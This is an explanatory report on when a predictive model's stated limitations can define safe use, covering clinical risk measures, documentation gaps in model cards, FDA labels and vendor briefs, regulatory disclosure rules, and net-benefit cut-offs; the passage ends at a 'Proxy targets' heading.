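# Whether a predictive model's stated limitations can define where it is safe to use

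## What it means for a predictive model to have limits

A predictive model uses recorded facts about a person to estimate something nobody yet knows about them, usually the probability of an event. Doctors use such estimates when choosing treatments, and courts, benefit agencies and schools use them in decisions about bail, payments and support for pupils. Much of the technical writing comes from medicine, where these models are usually called "clinical prediction models". *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (Collins, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024) describes them as estimating an individual's risk of an outcome from several characteristics, such as age, symptoms and blood pressure. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) cites QR4 as a typical case. QR4 estimates a person's chance of a cardiovascular event in the next ten years, and the estimate informs whether the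 person should change their habits or take a drug.

Every predictive model works better in some circumstances than in others, and developers usually list some of the circumstances they are unsure about. Whether those statements can define where a model is safe to use depends on what can go wrong with its predictions, and we need a few measures to describe that.

### From a record to a flag

Developers fit a model to the records of people whose outcome they already know. In logistic regression, a form common in medicine, the fitting gives each recorded characteristic (a "predictor") a weight. For a new person, the model multiplies each value by its weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and converts the total *s* into a probability:

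risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Take an invented clinic that wants to know which of its patients will need emergency admission to hospital in the next year. Its model has two predictors:

s = −6 + 0.05 × age + 1.2 × (1 if the patient was in hospital last year, otherwise 0)

For a 70-year-old who was in hospital last year, *s* is −1.3 and the risk is 21%. For a 40-year-old who was not, *s* is −4 and the risk is about 2%. Machine-learning models replace the weighted sum with a more elaborate calculation, but they still take in a record and produce a probability.

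A probability does not decide anything until someone attaches an action to it. The clinic does this with a threshold, the predicted risk at or above which it flags a patient. It chooses 15%, and a nurse telephones everyone flagged. The 70-year-old gets a call and the 40-year-old does not. A year later the clinic looks back at 1,000 patients:

| | Admitted | Not admitted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
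| Flagged | 80 | 220 | 300 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 680 | 700 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the outcome whom the model flagged, here 80 of 100 (80%). The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom it flagged, here 220 of 900 (24.4%). The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who had the outcome, here 80 of 300 (26.7%). Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, consider PPV more relevant in the clinic because it is calculated among flagged patients, whereas the other two measures group patients by an outcome nobody knows when the prediction is made. For the nurse, roughly one call in four goes to a patient who will be admitted. Accuracy is less helpful here because the model classified 760 of the 1,000 patients correctly,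 while a rule that flagged nobody would have got 900 right.

Two further measures, discrimination and calibration, assess the predicted risks before any threshold is applied. Discrimination is how well the model ranks people who will have the outcome above those who will not. It is usually measured by the c-statistic, also called AUROC. The clinic's patients form 90,000 pairs of one admitted and one non-admitted patient, and the c-statistic is the share of those pairs in which the admitted patient had the higher predicted risk (ties count as half). A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect ranking. Calibration is how closely the predicted risks match what happened. If the model is well calibrated, about 20 in 100 patients given a risk of 20% will be admitted. If the clinic's 300 flagged patients had an average predicted risk of 40%, the model would be overstating their risk,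 since only 26.7% of them were admitted.

Good discrimination does not guarantee good calibration. Van Calster and colleagues show this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They used data on 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. ADNEX ranked the women well, with a c-statistic of 0.91, but 23% more of them had cancer than it predicted. Dividing all of ADNEX's risks by 100 would leave the c-statistic the same, but no woman's risk would reach the 10% threshold that doctors often use to recommend more extensive surgery.

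At that 10% threshold, ADNEX flagged 578 women, of whom 414 had cancer. Its sensitivity was 95%, its false positive rate 36% and its PPV 72%. Because PPV depends on the group of people as well as the model, ADNEX's PPV is far better than the invented clinic's despite a worse false positive rate. The main reason is that almost half of the women had a malignant tumour, while only one in ten of the clinic's patients had an admission.

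### Five things a limit can concern

A predictive model's output rarely shows when the model is being used outside its limits. The textbook chapter *When Should You Trust Your Predictions?* notes that a model can almost always produce a prediction from the data it is given, even when a prediction is inappropriate. The clinic fitted its formula to adults, but the formula will still return a risk of 0.3% for a six-year-old, and that figure looks no different from the others.

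A validation study does not settle the matter either. External validation means testing a finished model on people from another place or a later time. Collins and colleagues object to calling a model "validated" merely because someone has done such a study, since the word suggests approval. Performance normally varies between populations, places and periods, so nobody can prove a model valid always and everywhere. The practical question is which changes in circumstances would make the predictions unreliable. Assessors using PROBAST+AI, a checklist for judging prediction models in healthcare, check whether a study's participants, predictors and outcome match the use they have in mind. These correspond to the people, the measurement and the target below. Time and the decision have separate headings because either can change while the other circumstances look the same.

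**People.** Suppose the clinic lends its model to a general practice where 20 in 1,000 patients will be admitted, compared with 100 in 1,000 at the clinic. Even if sensitivity and the false positive rate stay the same, the model will flag 16 of those 20 patients and about 240 of the other 980. The PPV drops from 26.7% to about 6%, and the nurse makes about 15 needless calls for each useful one. Both rates may well change too, if patients at the practice fall ill for different reasons.

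The same patient can yield different inputs depending on how they are measured. In *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019) give the example of a hospital replacing its blood glucose monitor with another maker's, which is calibrated differently and so shifts every reading by a constant. Another of their examples is self-reported body weight, which people tend to understate, especially if they are heavier. In *Quantitative prediction error analysis to investigate predictive performance under predictor measurement heterogeneity*, Luijken, Song and Groenwold (2022) estimated how this could affect a model that predicts the six-year risk of type 2 diabetes. They had checked the model on body mass index from medical examinations, and they simulated its use with self-reported height and weight. Discrimination barely changed, but calibration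 got worse, with predicted risks about 1.5 times too high in the extreme cases. They thought this was unlikely to change treatment, because the average predicted risk was only around 1%.

Measurement also includes when and how often staff take a reading. A nurse who is worried about a patient checks more often, so a model can use the frequency of checks as a sign of that worry. *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* (Pike, 2026) tested whether such patterns also improve predictions at other hospitals. Pike trained models on 7,762 intensive-care patients at one institution to predict death in hospital from the first 48 hours of records. Adding the timing and frequency of measurements improved predictions for later patients at the same institution (the c-statistic rose from 0.870 to 0.876) but brought no clear gain in 43,878 patients at 204 other hospitals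 (0.819 without, 0.818 with). Trends in the measured values, such as a rise or fall, improved predictions in both groups.

The differences are small, and the patients changed along with the hospitals, so that comparison cannot isolate the effect of measurement. A second experiment comes closer because it kept the patients the same. Pike removed the last 12 hours of readings from the records of the patients at the other hospitals and compared the result with removing equally many readings at random. The error in the predicted probabilities rose in every model, but about four times as much in the model that used timing and frequency as in the one that used only values and trends. This weakness is not inherent in using such patterns. When Pike trained models on the many-hospital data instead, the patterns helped there and also carried over to the single institution. He concludes that developers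 should test models across measurement conditions as well as across populations.

**Time.** A model fitted to the past depends on the future resembling it, and that resemblance can fail without warning. *When Should You Trust Your Predictions?* uses a model of daily passenger numbers at a Chicago train station, fitted to data from 2001 to August 2016. The model did well on the last two weeks of that period, which were left out of the fitting. For 15 August 2016 it predicted 20.3, in the dataset's units, and the true figure was 20.6. For 1 June 2020, during the pandemic, it predicted 20.1, but the true figure was 0.002. Its 95% interval for that day, 15.9 to 24.3, was about as wide as the intervals for 2016, so it gave no sign that the prediction was less reliable. Such change is called drift, and most of it is slower than a pandemic.

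A model predicts whatever outcome its developers could find in the data, which may be only a proxy for what the decision is about. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019) examined a commercial algorithm that health systems used to find patients with complex needs who should get additional help. The algorithm predicted the cost of care as a proxy for illness. Cost also depends on access to care, which is unequal, so Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. Removing the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients receiving additional help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Better calibration for cost would not have fixed this, because a model can predict spending perfectly and still misjudge which patients are sickest.

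**Decision.** The invented clinic's managers might instead use the list of flagged patients to postpone planned operations, on the ground that high-risk patients are likely to have a bad year. The figures in the table above would not change, but 220 patients who would have received an unnecessary phone call would lose an operation date instead. A 15% threshold that was sensible for phone calls may be indefensible for surgery, because a threshold implies a judgement about how harmful each kind of error is relative to the other. For ADNEX, a threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine women who have extensive surgery for a benign tumour for each woman who has it for a cancer. Van Calster and colleagues report that clinicians from different countries considered thresholds from 5% to 40% reasonable. A 5% threshold allows nineteen such operations per cancer, and a 40% threshold allows three for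 every two cancers. They conclude that good discrimination and calibration can never show by themselves that a model should be used. Showing that requires a measure such as net benefit, which counts true positives and subtracts false positives weighted by their relative harm.

### Stated limitations and conditions of use

A stated limitation is a developer's or vendor's statement of where a model is untested, weak or unsuitable, such as "not validated in children." In this example, evidence about children is lacking, so the model might work well or badly for them. The statement also leaves open what a doctor should do if the software displays a risk for a twelve-year-old.

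A condition of use is a checkable rule for when the model may be used and what happens when it may not. An example is "The software returns no score for patients under 18, and a named clinician assesses them instead." A computer can apply this rule every time because the patient's age is in the record, and when there is no score, a specific person is responsible for the decision.

Software can enforce an age limit and still return a result for someone outside it. FRAX is an online calculator that estimates a person's ten-year probability of a bone fracture. According to its *Calculation Tool* page, the model accepts ages between 40 and 90. If a user enters an age outside that range, the program computes the probability at 40 or 90, whichever is nearer, so a woman of 30 receives the same figure as a woman of 40 with the same answers. If the user leaves a risk factor blank, the program treats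 the answer as "no", so not knowing whether a parent broke a hip counts the same as knowing that neither did. FRAX discloses both rules, and the age rule keeps the formula from running beyond its range. But a user who has not read the notes gets a number that looks like any other, and no one is told to assess the patient in some other way.

Conditions of use can do harm too. A cut-off at 18 withholds the model from 17-year-olds, though it would probably work as well for most of them as for 18-year-olds, and the clinician who takes over may predict less accurately than the model. In the diabetes example, Luijken, Song and Groenwold suggest either requiring staff to use a scale and measuring tape, or refitting the model to self-reported figures before anyone uses it. They judge the second option probably not worth the effort of another study. Someone has to make these judgements, but healthcare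 may have no body that insists on it. In 2025, Moons and colleagues described the use of prediction models as "largely unregulated and non-standardised".

Developers and deployers (the hospitals, agencies, courts and firms that use a model) can turn some stated limitations into conditions of use more completely than others before the model affects anyone. An age limit is easy, since a programmer can write it in an afternoon and test it on invented patients. A rule about measurement needs a record of how staff obtained each value, and many records hold only the value. A date is easy to check, but no date entered in 2016 would have shown the Chicago model's users when its predictions would fail. Someone with data on illness can find a mismatch between cost and illness beforehand, if they think to compare the two. Some of the evidence about decisions may not exist yet, because staff have not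 started using the model and nobody can observe what they do with a flag or what happens to patients as a result.

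## How developers state a model's limitations, and what they leave out

A hospital cannot base a rule on an unrecorded limitation. Developers record limitations in several kinds of document, which differ in their readers and required content.

| Document | Who writes it | Who reads it | What it must contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | The developer | People who download the model | Nothing by law, though a widely used template exists |
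| Medical device summary and label (US) | Usually the manufacturer | Buyers, clinicians and the public | Intended use and a comparison with an earlier device; for prescription devices, also hazards and precautions |
| Vendor brief | The firm that sells the model | Staff at customer hospitals | What the vendor chooses, plus any disclosures the law requires |
| Usage policy | The company that offers a general-purpose model | Customers who accept its terms | What the company chooses, usually a list of forbidden and restricted uses |

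Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in their 2019 paper, *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. Their template has nine sections, including one for caveats and one for intended use, where the developer also names uses that are out of scope. In one example card, for a model that detects smiles in photographs, they warn against using the model to judge emotions, because the people who labelled the photographs recorded only what each face looked like. They could write this useful warning about a proxy target before anyone had misused the model.

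Medical devices have a more formal system. A manufacturer that wants to sell AI software for clinical use in the United States normally applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Most use the 510(k) route, showing that their product is substantially equivalent to a device already on the market, which does not always require new clinical evidence. The manufacturer writes an "indications for use" statement describing what the device is for and sometimes which patients, and the FDA publishes a summary of the application.

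Many predictive models in hospitals come with the patient-record software. Epic, a large American supplier of such software, gives its customers a brief for each model. *Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models* (Lu, Callahan and colleagues, 2022) compares these briefs to the leaflet in a packet of medicine. A nurse who sees only a model's score on a screen may never read its brief.

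### Missing limitations and missing evidence

Most model cards have no section on limitations. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. On 1 October 2022 the site held 74,970 models. Of these, 32,111 (43%) had a card, and they accounted for 90.5% of downloads. A keyword search found a limitations section in 17.4% of cards, a training section in 74.3% and an evaluation section in 15.4%. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 39% had a limitations section.

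These figures are only a rough guide to how open developers are. A keyword search can miss a caveat that appears under another heading, and a long limitations section may contain nothing useful. They are also old, and the site had nearly twice as many models by March 2023. Many of those models process language or images and do not predict anything about a person.

As part of the same study, a Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. Weekly downloads of these models then rose moderately compared with those of 92 similar models, so fuller documentation did not seem to put users off. An earlier Hugging Face survey had found that developers considered the limitations and uses sections the hardest to write. One likely reason is that describing a limitation takes evidence. A developer who has never tested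 a model on children can quickly say so, but needs a study to say how large its errors on children are.

Epic's briefs contained more information than most model cards. Lu and colleagues reviewed the March 2021 briefs for 12 widely used Epic models, which predicted outcomes such as sepsis, readmission and missed appointments. They combined 15 sets of reporting guidelines into a list of 220 items. Four reviewers judged which items applied to each model and whether the brief covered them, and a fifth person settled disagreements. The median brief covered 39% of the applicable items, and the best covered 47%.

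The 39% figure makes the briefs look worse than they were, because the list was very long. It included 28 measures of performance, several of them nearly redundant, and 77 of its items came from a single guideline. Excluding the performance measures, however, raised the median only to 43%. Which items were missing matters more than how many. All 12 briefs described how and by whom the model should be used, and all gave a c-statistic, but only 67% gave a positive predictive value and 42% a sensitivity. None gave a confidence interval or any other indication of how uncertain the performance figures were. At most one of the 12 warned users when to stop using the model.

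Epic updated its documentation after the researchers gave it feedback, so their count applies only to the 2021 briefs. The missing information about uncertainty mattered for models of that generation. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled 22 studies by outside researchers and found that every model's performance varied widely between studies. Epic replied, in a statement reported by TechTarget, that most of those studies had tested its first-generation models and that its current sepsis model can be adapted to each hospital.

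*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) covers the public summaries of 691 AI devices that the FDA cleared between 1995 and July 2023. Of these summaries, 660 (95.5%) omitted the demographic make-up of the people studied, 564 omitted the number of study sites, and 368 omitted the sample size. Only 43 included a positive predictive value. A hospital buying one of these devices usually could not have told from the summary whether patients like its own had taken part in the testing.

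Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, looked at 903 devices listed up to August 2024:

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer reported one | 505 | 55.9% |
| Manufacturer stated that there was none | 218 | 24.1% |
| No information either way | 180 | 19.9% |

The 218 manufacturers' statements may be the more worrying result clinically, but a hospital that reads one knows it will have to test the device or do without clinical evidence. For the 180 devices in the last row, a hospital cannot tell whether a study exists. Of the studies that manufacturers did report, only 28.7% came with information on results by sex and 23.2% on results by age.

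Both reviews have two weaknesses as evidence about predictive models. First, about three-quarters of the devices are for radiology, and many of those process or interpret a scan instead of estimating a future risk. Second, both reviews rely on public documents. Manufacturers may have given the FDA more than it published, so someone may still have collected a figure that is missing from these documents, but a deployer cannot use it.

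Lin and colleagues found that 19.3% of devices cleared from 2021 onwards had some assessment of bias, such as separate results for men and women, compared with 2.5% of earlier devices. But the share with a reported safety assessment fell from 36.8% to 13.4%. Missing warnings can also lead to a recall. At least one of the 113 recalls in their data concerned precautionary statements that were absent from a device's labelling.

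Age is a good test of labelling because an age limit is easy to apply. In *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications*, Zapotoczny, Goyal and colleagues (2026) found indications statements for 948 of the 952 AI devices on the FDA's list in November 2024. In 565 of those statements (59.6%), the manufacturer did not mention age. Only 42 devices had an indication specifically covering patients under 18, and five distinct products were exclusively for children.

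When a label gives no age, a clinician cannot tell whether the manufacturer tested the device on children and found it satisfactory, or never considered them. A label that makes a broad claim about age may be no more helpful. Another 102 devices had labels that covered all ages or referred generally to adults and children, but the researchers found no registered trial number for any of them, so they could not verify that children had taken part in the testing. Zapotoczny and colleagues partly blame American regulations, which contain no instructions about age for device labels, unlike those for drug labels.

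### Which limitations someone can check

How useful a stated limitation is to a deployer depends on its wording. Some limitations can be checked as written, such as "18 years and older" from the device labels. Two hospitals applying that wording would exclude the same patients. Zapotoczny and colleagues found a numerical minimum age in only 156 of the 948 statements, about one in six. A few manufacturers used body size instead, such as a weight above 10 kg and a height of 110 cm. This is just as precise, but a hospital can check it only if staff have measured the patient recently.

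Other limitations can't be applied until someone turns them into a number. "Adult patients", another phrase from the labels, looks almost the same as "18 years and older", but the FDA's device centre counts people as paediatric patients until their 22nd birthday. One hospital might therefore set its software to accept patients from 18 and another from 22, and both could defend their reading. Broad descriptions like this were the most common way of stating age, appearing in 224 of the 383 statements that mentioned it.

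Warnings about data are often vague too. According to Liang and colleagues, developers who fill in the limitations section often mention that their training data covered too little. A deployer needs to know which groups were underrepresented and how many people from each were included. "Few patients over 80" could mean three patients or three hundred, which would call for different precautions.

General disclaimers are harder to use. Liang and colleagues quote the statement that a model "should not be considered a clinical diagnostic tool". A hospital can comply by not buying the model for diagnosis, but once the model is in use for something else, the patient's record doesn't show whether a doctor has treated its output as a diagnosis. The disclaimer also contains no information about which predictions are likely to be wrong. It mainly settles who is responsible if someone relies on the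 model for diagnosis anyway.

A disclaimer on a model card can be worth including, since anyone can download a model from Hugging Face and use it without speaking to the developer. This may explain why Liang and colleagues found disclaimers in 89.2% of the completed limitations sections for the top 100 models, but in only 11.6% of all completed limitations sections.

The same wording can also fall into different categories for different deployers. Software can easily enforce a limit on input length. But a developer's warning that a model "may" share the biases of an older model it was built on is of little use to a hospital that can't measure them, because it omits the affected group and the direction and size of the error. A research team with suitable data could investigate the warning and replace it with something more exact.

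### General-purpose models

The documents above mostly concern models with a defined task. The invented clinic's model from the previous section predicts one outcome from two facts about a patient, so its developer could list the circumstances it had tested. A large language model responds to almost any text with more text. One user may paste in a discharge letter and ask how likely the patient is to return to hospital, while another may paste in a job application and ask whether the applicant would stay for two years. Each user chooses the predictors and the outcome by writing the request, and the company that built the model may have tested neither combination.

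Nobody can list all such uses in advance. Testing a sample of them helps, but a result for one request may not hold for a similar one. Zapotoczny and colleagues write that language models for children's medicine are also difficult to evaluate because their output can vary with the wording of the request and between attempts, and because companies update the models frequently. When they wrote, the FDA had not authorised any device that uses a large language model.

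Companies restrict broad categories of decision in their usage policies. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 forbids users from providing tailored medical or legal advice that requires a licence unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. It also forbids automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review. These areas include medicine, law, employment and essential government services, the last of which would presumably cover many decisions about benefits.

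Anthropic's policy of September 2025 sets two conditions for what it calls high-risk uses. A qualified professional in the field must review the output before it is final, and the deployer must tell people that it is using AI. The high-risk uses include medical, legal and hiring decisions, but public benefits are not listed separately. The conditions apply to output for consumers but not to dealings between businesses, so an employer that uses the model internally to sort job applications may be unsure whether it has to meet them.

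Google's shorter policy, from December 2024, forbids automated decisions that materially harm a person's rights if no human supervises them. Its examples include healthcare, law, employment and social welfare, so it mentions welfare benefits more directly than the other two companies' policies do. Its requirement for human supervision is the loosest of the three, since the supervisor need not be a doctor or lawyer and need not see each case.

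| Decision | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical and legal | Licensed professional involved in tailored advice; human review of high-stakes decisions | Review by a qualified professional, and disclosure, in consumer uses | Human supervision of harmful automated decisions |
| Hiring | Human review | Review by a qualified professional, and disclosure, in consumer uses | Human supervision |
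| Benefits | Human review, under essential government services | No entry of its own among high-risk uses | Human supervision, under social welfare |

All three policies require someone to take an action, which many device labels do not. A deployer can check that a reviewer signed off each decision, but the rules don't help the reviewer decide which outputs to distrust. The developer of a risk calculator can at least report that its calibration was poor in people over 80. A rule requiring review of every medical decision applies equally to the model's best and worst predictions, and a tired reviewer might well approve both.

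### Legal duties to disclose limitations

Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems to give deployers instructions for use. The high-risk category includes many systems for hiring, public benefits, education and medical devices. The instructions must cover the system's intended purpose, its accuracy, the circumstances that could affect that accuracy, and known or foreseeable circumstances in which using the system could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. Where appropriate, they must also include performance for particular groups of people and specifications for the input data.

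Article 13's requirements correspond closely to the gaps in the studies above. A manufacturer that followed them could hardly omit every figure about the people it had tested. The provider must also describe the human oversight arrangements, so the instructions have to include some actions as well as warnings. Article 13 does not set a numerical threshold at which a deployer must stop using a system, though other parts of the Act include duties to monitor systems and suspend their use.

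Deployers will have to wait for these instructions, because the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products such as medical devices, the date has moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Under the Act, a company that changes the purpose of a general-purpose model to a high-risk use takes on the provider's duties, so it must describe the limits of that use. This is sensible, because the original developer may never learn that the use exists.

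A more specific US rule for software that holds patient records is ending. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs a voluntary certification programme for this software, but healthcare providers need certified software to take part in a Medicare programme that affects their payments. In 2024, 99% of hospitals had certified software, according to survey data in Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026).

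ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025) describes the facts, called "source attributes", that developers of certified software had to provide about each predictive tool they supplied. They had to state the tool's intended use, patients and users, and whether it was meant to inform, augment or replace clinical management. Under the heading "cautioned out-of-scope use", they had to describe tasks, situations and populations for which users should be careful about applying the tool, as well as its known risks and limitations.

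A developer could probably have met the last requirement with a sentence as vague as those on many model cards. But every developer had to address the same headings, so a hospital could compare tools and notice what was missing. Clinicians did not automatically see the answers. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) explains that each customer organisation decided who could see them, where and when, and it encourages clinicians to ask their leadership and software developers for access.

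In December 2025, ONC proposed to abolish these requirements, and it did so in its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), published on 28 October 2026. As National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* explains, the rule removes both the source attributes and a separate duty on developers to manage the risks of their predictive tools. The change takes effect on 28 December 2026. ONC dropped many of its other proposals after public comment, removing 14 certification criteria instead of the 34 it had planned.

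ONC argues that developers who spend less time on certification will have more time for what their customers need. The law firm Reed Smith reports that the proposal also cited the disclosures' lack of demonstrated clinical utility. According to National Law Review, ONC relied in the final rule on developers' reports that most clinical users did not engage with the information. Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) describes hospitals' and clinicians' objection that they would have to do more of the vetting themselves without standard disclosures.

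Low use by clinicians is a problem for a rule meant to inform them, but it is weaker evidence that the disclosures had no value. Some clinicians may not have had access, because their employers controlled it. The information may also have been most useful to the small teams who choose a model and set its thresholds. One such team could protect thousands of patients by reading the list once, which would barely show up in a count of clinicians' clicks.

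Developers may still publish the same information. Epic describes its source attributes as one way it reduces risk, along with software design and testing. The FDA's requirements still apply to tools that count as medical devices, and ONC may address AI oversight again in a later rule. Meanwhile, a hospital can ask in its contract for a developer to state a tool's limitations under fixed headings.

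## Turning a stated limitation into a condition of use

Suppose the developer of the invented clinic's model supplies a brief with it, and the brief includes the sentence "Not tested in low-risk populations." The general practice that wants to borrow the model has 1,000 patients, about 20 of whom have an emergency admission each year. Its manager cannot tell from the sentence whether 20 in 1,000 counts as low-risk, or what to do if it does. Turning the sentence into a condition of use means answering six questions:

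1. What decision will the model inform?
2. What would staff do without the model?
3. How harmful is each kind of error compared with the other?
4. What fact will someone check?
5. At what value does the check fail?
6. What happens when it fails, and who is responsible?

A developer can often say which fact to check. Setting the cut-off is harder, because it depends on what the deployer does with a flag and how much harm a wrong flag causes. This is probably one reason developers' documents contain so few cut-offs.

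*From Prediction to Action* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes something similar for models that guide public health programmes. It calls for a map from a model's outputs to the actions they may support, and for conditions of reliability set before deployment rather than inferred after harm has occurred. The paper is a short perspective and gives no method for calculating a cut-off. For models that flag people, medical statisticians can calculate one using net benefit.

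Some of the answers are easy for the general practice. The practice uses the model to decide which patients a nurse telephones, and without it she telephones nobody. The manager needs to check what share of patients had an emergency admission last year, and can count them from the practice's records. The manager should then consider the harms, because the cut-off depends on them.

### Net benefit

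Net benefit uses an exchange rate between useful and needless flags to put them on one scale. Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models*, describe this rate as a clinical judgement that people can reach by answering simple questions. The clinic could ask its staff how many needless calls they would make to reach one patient heading for an emergency admission. Suppose they settle on nine.

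That answer fixes the threshold. If the nurse calls ten patients who each have a 10% risk, she will on average make one useful call and nine needless ones, which is exactly the most that staff would accept. They should therefore call patients whose risk is above 10% and leave the others alone. In general, if *B* is the benefit of a useful call, *H* is the harm of a needless one and *t* is the threshold, the two balance when

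t × B = (1 − t) × H, so H/B = t/(1 − t)

At a threshold of 10%, *H/B* is 0.1/0.9, or one-ninth, the same ratio as for ADNEX in the first section.

The formula for net benefit, given in *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, uses this ratio to weight the false positives:

NB = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

*TP* is the number of true positives, *FP* the number of false positives and *n* the number of people assessed. The clinic has been using a threshold of 15%, so it now lowers it to 10%. To keep the figures from the first section, assume that none of its 1,000 patients had a predicted risk between 10% and 15%. The model still flags 80 patients who were admitted and 220 who were not:

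NB = 80/1,000 − (220/1,000) × (0.1/0.9) = 0.080 − 0.024 = 0.056

A net benefit of 0.056 is equivalent to reaching 56 in every 1,000 patients before an admission, with no needless calls. Whether that is good depends on the alternatives. Calling nobody has a net benefit of zero. Calling everybody also has a net benefit of zero here, because each useful call counts as much as nine needless ones, so 100 useful calls offset 900 needless ones. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, which concerns screening for opioid misuse, credits a classifier with clinical value only if it beats both policies. The clinic's model meets this condition because its net benefit is above zero.

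### Putting a number on "low-risk"

At the general practice, the same sensitivity and false positive rate produce 16 useful calls and about 240 needless ones:

NB = 16/1,000 − (240/1,000) × (0.1/0.9) = 0.016 − 0.027 = −0.011

The practice would do better to call nobody. Somewhere between an admission rate of 2% and one of 10%, the model stops doing harm and becomes useful. To find that point, it helps to write net benefit in terms of rates, as *Intercontinental validation of a clinical prediction model* does in a study of deaths after hip fracture. With *p* for the share of patients who have the outcome,

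NB = sensitivity × p − false positive rate × (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Setting this to zero and rearranging gives the break-even rate:

p/(1 − p) = (false positive rate / sensitivity) × t/(1 − t) = (0.244/0.8) × (1/9) = 0.034

So *p* is about 3.3%, and the developer's sentence can become a rule: "The practice uses the model only if at least 3.3% of its patients had an emergency admission last year. Otherwise the practice manager keeps the flags off and counts again in twelve months." This practice fails the check because its rate is 2%.

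The calculation holds only if the sensitivity and false positive rate are the same at the practice as at the clinic, which nobody can confirm without outcomes from the practice's own patients. It also requires a useful call to be equally valuable in both places.

The admission-rate cut-off depends on what staff would do without the model. Suppose the nurse already calls everyone who was in hospital last year, and that at the clinic this simple rule would reach 50 of the 100 patients who were admitted, with 100 needless calls. The rule's net benefit there is 0.039, which is still lower than the model's. But the rule leads to far fewer needless calls than the model, which matters more where admissions are rare. If the rule's error rates also carry over to other practices, the model is better only where the admission rate is above about 4.7%. A practice with a 4% rate would therefore benefit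 from the model if it now calls nobody, but would do worse if it switched to the model from the simple rule.

The admission rate at which the model is useful also has an upper limit. Once about 30% of patients are admitted, calling everyone is better than using the model, because the benefit lost by missing patients outweighs the effort saved by making fewer calls. A developer who warns that a model is "untested in high-risk populations" is unlikely to have this limit in mind, since the model may rank patients as well there as anywhere else.

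This method works for the practice because the only thing assumed to differ is how common admissions are. It doesn't work for "not tested in children" because the formula needs the model's sensitivity in children, which nobody knows. A deployer can still set a condition, such as a minimum age of 18, but that limit is based on where the evidence stops, not on where the model starts to do harm. Software also has to check the age of every patient, whereas the practice manager counts admissions once a year.

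### Whether such cut-offs are falsely precise

The 3.3% figure rests on how a few nurses answered a hypothetical question, not on a measurement of the harm of a needless phone call. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, a study of radiotherapy for breast cancer, traces net benefit to a formula by Peirce that assigns a profit to each true positive and a loss to each false positive. It adds that both are unknown in most applications and impossible to measure. A manager who sees "3.3%" in a policy may well mistake it for an empirical finding.

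The table shows how much the answer matters. The same patients are flagged throughout, and only the number of needless calls that staff would accept for each useful one changes.

| Needless calls accepted per useful call | Equivalent threshold | Break-even admission rate |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 5% | 1.6% |
| 9 | 10% | 3.3% |
| 4 | 20% | 7.1% |

In this example, most of the imprecision in the break-even rate comes from the judgement about harm rather than from uncertainty about the model. The clinic estimated sensitivity from only 100 admitted patients, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 87%. Across that range, the break-even rate would fall only from 3.7% to 3.0%.

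Someone still makes the judgement when it goes unstated, though. The software has to flag patients at some level of risk, and whoever sets that level in effect chooses an exchange rate between useful and needless calls. When the clinic picked 15%, it was treating a useful call as worth about 5.7 needless ones, although nobody had said so and the staff turned out to disagree. It is easier for a nurse to challenge a stated figure such as "nine needless calls" than a default setting. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg propose labelling the threshold axis of their graphs "preference", which at least makes the threshold hard to mistake for a measurement.

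Staff often don't need to agree on an exact figure either. Anyone who would accept fewer than the general practice's 15 needless calls per useful one should reject the model, so a nurse who would accept four and a doctor who would accept twelve should make the same decision. A decision curve applies this idea by plotting net benefit across a range of thresholds, which Van Calster, Wynants and colleagues (2018), in *Reporting and Interpreting Decision Curve Analysis*, describe as clinically reasonable thresholds. If the model is worth using at all of them, or at none, the disagreement doesn't affect the decision. If the answer changes within the range, as it would for a practice with an admission rate of 4%, the condition should state who decides and require them to record their reasons.

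The objection is stronger against the check than against the cut-off. A practice with 1,000 patients and a true admission rate of 3.3% would record about 22 to 44 admissions in most years. Under a strict rule, its manager could switch the model on or off each January because of chance alone. Averaging several years would help, as would leaving the model on or off as it was when the recorded rate is within a set margin of 3.3%.

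### Proxy targets

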